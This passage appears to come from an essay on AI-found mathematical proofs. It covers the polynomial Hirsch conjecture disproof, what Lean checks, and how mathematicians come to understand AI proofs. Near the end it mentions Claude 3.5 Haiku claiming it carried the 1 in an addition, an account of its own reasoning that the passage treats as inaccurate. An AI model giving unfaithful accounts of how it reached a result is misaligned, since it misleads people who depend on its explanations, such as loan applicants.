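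Neither study shows whether AI judges do better than people. Du and colleagues had no human judges. Their models rated every step by its effect on the final answer, while the people in the other experiment chose among four sentences based on their effect on the next one. Without training, the models and the people both did better than chance, but not by enough to be useful. The trained models had seen many steps with their measured importance, and people might improve with the same practice. The largest model used as a judge had 32 billion parameters, so the leading models might also do better.

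### What Lean checks

Mathematicians can write steps that leave readers much less to guess. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a 57-page disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, found by one of its models, along with a version in Lean, the proof-checking language that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 used for the logic problems described in an earlier section.

The conjecture is about polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides, called facets, in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the number of edges on the shortest route between the two corners that are farthest apart. A cube has 3 dimensions and 6 facets, and its opposite corners are 3 edges apart. In 1957, Warren Hirsch proposed that the diameter is never more than the number of facets minus the number of dimensions, which for a cube is 6 − 3 = 3. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a polytope that exceeds this limit by 5 percent.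 That left open a weaker conjecture, that the diameter always stays below some fixed polynomial in the numbers of facets and dimensions, such as the number of facets squared times the number of dimensions. OpenAI's model described a family of polytopes whose diameters eventually outgrow every such polynomial.

To see what a checker does with a proof like this, it helps to start with the definition that Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, attributes to David Hilbert. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, one of the form "P" and one of the form "if P then Q". For example:

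1. A cube has 6 facets.
2. If a cube has 6 facets, it has an even number of facets.
3. A cube has an even number of facets.

A program can accept line 3 just by comparing it with the other two, without any notion of what a cube is. Lines 1 and 2 need the same kind of support, and so on down to the axioms. Lean's rules are more elaborate, and its proofs usually cite theorems from a shared library. But whenever a proof uses a theorem, Lean checks that the proof has already established exactly what the theorem requires, and that the theorem's conclusion matches what the proof uses next. A proof with a gap fails, even if the missing step seems obvious to a person.

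Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Suppose the file had defined the diameter as the *longest* route between two corners that never visits a corner twice. On a cube, such a route can pass through all 8 corners, so the diameter would be 7 instead of 3. A d-dimensional cube has 2d facets, and its longest route has 2ᵈ − 1 edges, which grows faster than any polynomial in d. Lean would accept this easy "disproof", even though it would have nothing to do with the conjecture. Someone therefore has to read the definitions and the final statement, as with DeepSeek-R1's translation of "in Tokyo", but that is much less work than reading the proof.

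### What mathematicians say they understood

In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts reports not having looked at the proof but believing the result because of the Lean certificate. Huiberts studies linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan within limits such as a budget or a number of machine hours. The possible plans form a polytope, and the simplex method, a standard way to find the best one, moves along the edges from corner to corner. If two corners are extremely far apart, even the shortest route between them takes many steps. The disproof of the conjecture therefore ends the hope that the simplex method, as theorists traditionally describe it, always finishes in a number of steps that is polynomial in the size of the problem.

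Huiberts also explains why this hardly matters in practice. The number of dimensions of the smallest polytope in the construction is 1 followed by ten billion billion zeros, a figure that an AI model supplied. Real software also uses tricks that the theory ignores, such as slightly altering the limits in the problem. Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that a simplex method with such alterations takes only polynomial time, so the disproof means that the alterations provably speed it up. Understanding what the theorem says and what follows from it did not require knowing why it is true.

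Gil Kalai tried to settle the conjecture in 2010 through Polymath3, an open online collaboration. Four days after OpenAI's release, he welcomed the result in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) and wrote that Jesus De Loera was planning an online seminar to study it and related work. Lean had already checked the proof, but two days after Kalai's post, Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that no mathematician had publicly gone through it.

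Mathematicians did this kind of work on an earlier result, a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist, which OpenAI released in October. These zeros are hypothetical points where certain functions used to study prime numbers would equal zero, and their existence would have made the primes behave very strangely. According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, mathematicians spent the following weeks posting simpler and simpler versions of the proof. Ben Green of Oxford produced one by discussing the problem with OpenAI's Astra model, and claimed no originality for it. Terence Tao, in a post sketching the proof, called Green's version "particularly elegant". Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and others then used AI models to simplify it further, and Barreto's version is three pages long.

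The same thing has begun for matrix multiplication. In *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, the computer scientist Shpilka (2026) rewrote the October proof that two large n × n matrices can be multiplied in about n^2.25 operations.

A correct proof may still need rewriting before people can understand it easily. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that a proof is easier to understand when it is short, not counting definitions and theorems that mathematicians already share. An AI system can make a proof needlessly long by failing to introduce a definition that would save repetition. For example, a proof that repeats a 30-line argument 20 times takes 600 lines, while one that states the argument once and cites it 20 times, with one line per citation, takes 50. Lean accepts both versions, but a reader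 of the short one can see that the proof uses the same argument each time.

Length alone can't determine whether people understand a proof, because citing a known theorem saves work only for readers who know it. Barreto said the aim was to use more elementary tools, and that the proof got shorter as a result. Still, some proofs are too long for anyone. Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) describes Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, as an archive of 17 million lines of Lean. Anyone can inspect any line, but reading them all at one per second would take more than six months without a break.

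### Checking, knowing what mattered, and grasping why

A person can have any one of these without the others. A program has checked every formal step of the Hirsch disproof without understanding it. Anyone who reads James's problem can see why the answer is 540, but most participants could not tell which sentence had steered the model.

Those participants had a lot of trouble working out which earlier results each step depends on. A computer can list these exactly for a formal proof, because the proof records what each step uses. But the list doesn't show which steps matter most. Once the unused lines are removed, every remaining line is necessary to the proof as written, a routine inequality as much as the central idea. When mathematicians talk about the key step, they usually mean something closer to what Du and colleagues measured, the step that was hard to find and that makes the rest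 fairly easy once somebody has it.

Understanding why a result holds is harder still. A mathematician told Fortune (2026) that to understand something is to "make it fit in your brain", so well that you could work out the result again from the idea. A certificate doesn't fit in this way, though three pages might. Someone who has a certificate can't easily tell, for example, whether the enormous number of dimensions in the Hirsch disproof is unavoidable or only a side effect of this construction.

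A reader who understood the disproof completely would know why the conjecture is false, but not how the model discovered that. The proof describes the polytopes that worked, but not the constructions that failed or what led the model to try this one. Faisal notes that OpenAI has not disclosed what it asked the model to do or how much people steered it. If we deleted a necessary line, Lean would reject the proof, but the model might have settled on its construction long before it wrote that line. So a formal proof can fully explain a theorem without explaining what caused the model's behaviour. This doesn't affect the theorem, but it matters to anyone who wants to predict what the model will do on a problem where no checker is available.

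For many purposes, though, checking is enough. Someone who was about to spend a year trying to prove the polynomial Hirsch conjecture now knows not to, without having to read 57 pages. People who want more than that can ask for an explanation. Bryce Kerr, who wrote another of the new proofs about Landau–Siegel zeros, told Quanta Magazine, "I generally won't read AI papers directly." Kerr asks an AI model for the main idea, tries to fill in the details without help, and goes back with questions when stuck, much as a reader might with a human author.

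This seems a good answer for mathematics, because a reader who tries to fill in the details of a misleading summary will probably find that they don't work. Checking still takes effort. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes asking two or three other models what is wrong with a promising argument, then reading it critically anyway, since the models' agreement doesn't establish that the argument is correct. Some mathematicians would say that understanding was always the point. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

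Explanations are harder to check outside mathematics. A bank's model can summarise why it rejected a loan application and answer any number of follow-up questions, but its replies may be no more accurate than Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 when adding two numbers. The applicant cannot check the explanation by filling in missing details, as a reader can with a proof, and has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, so testing it still requires an intervention.
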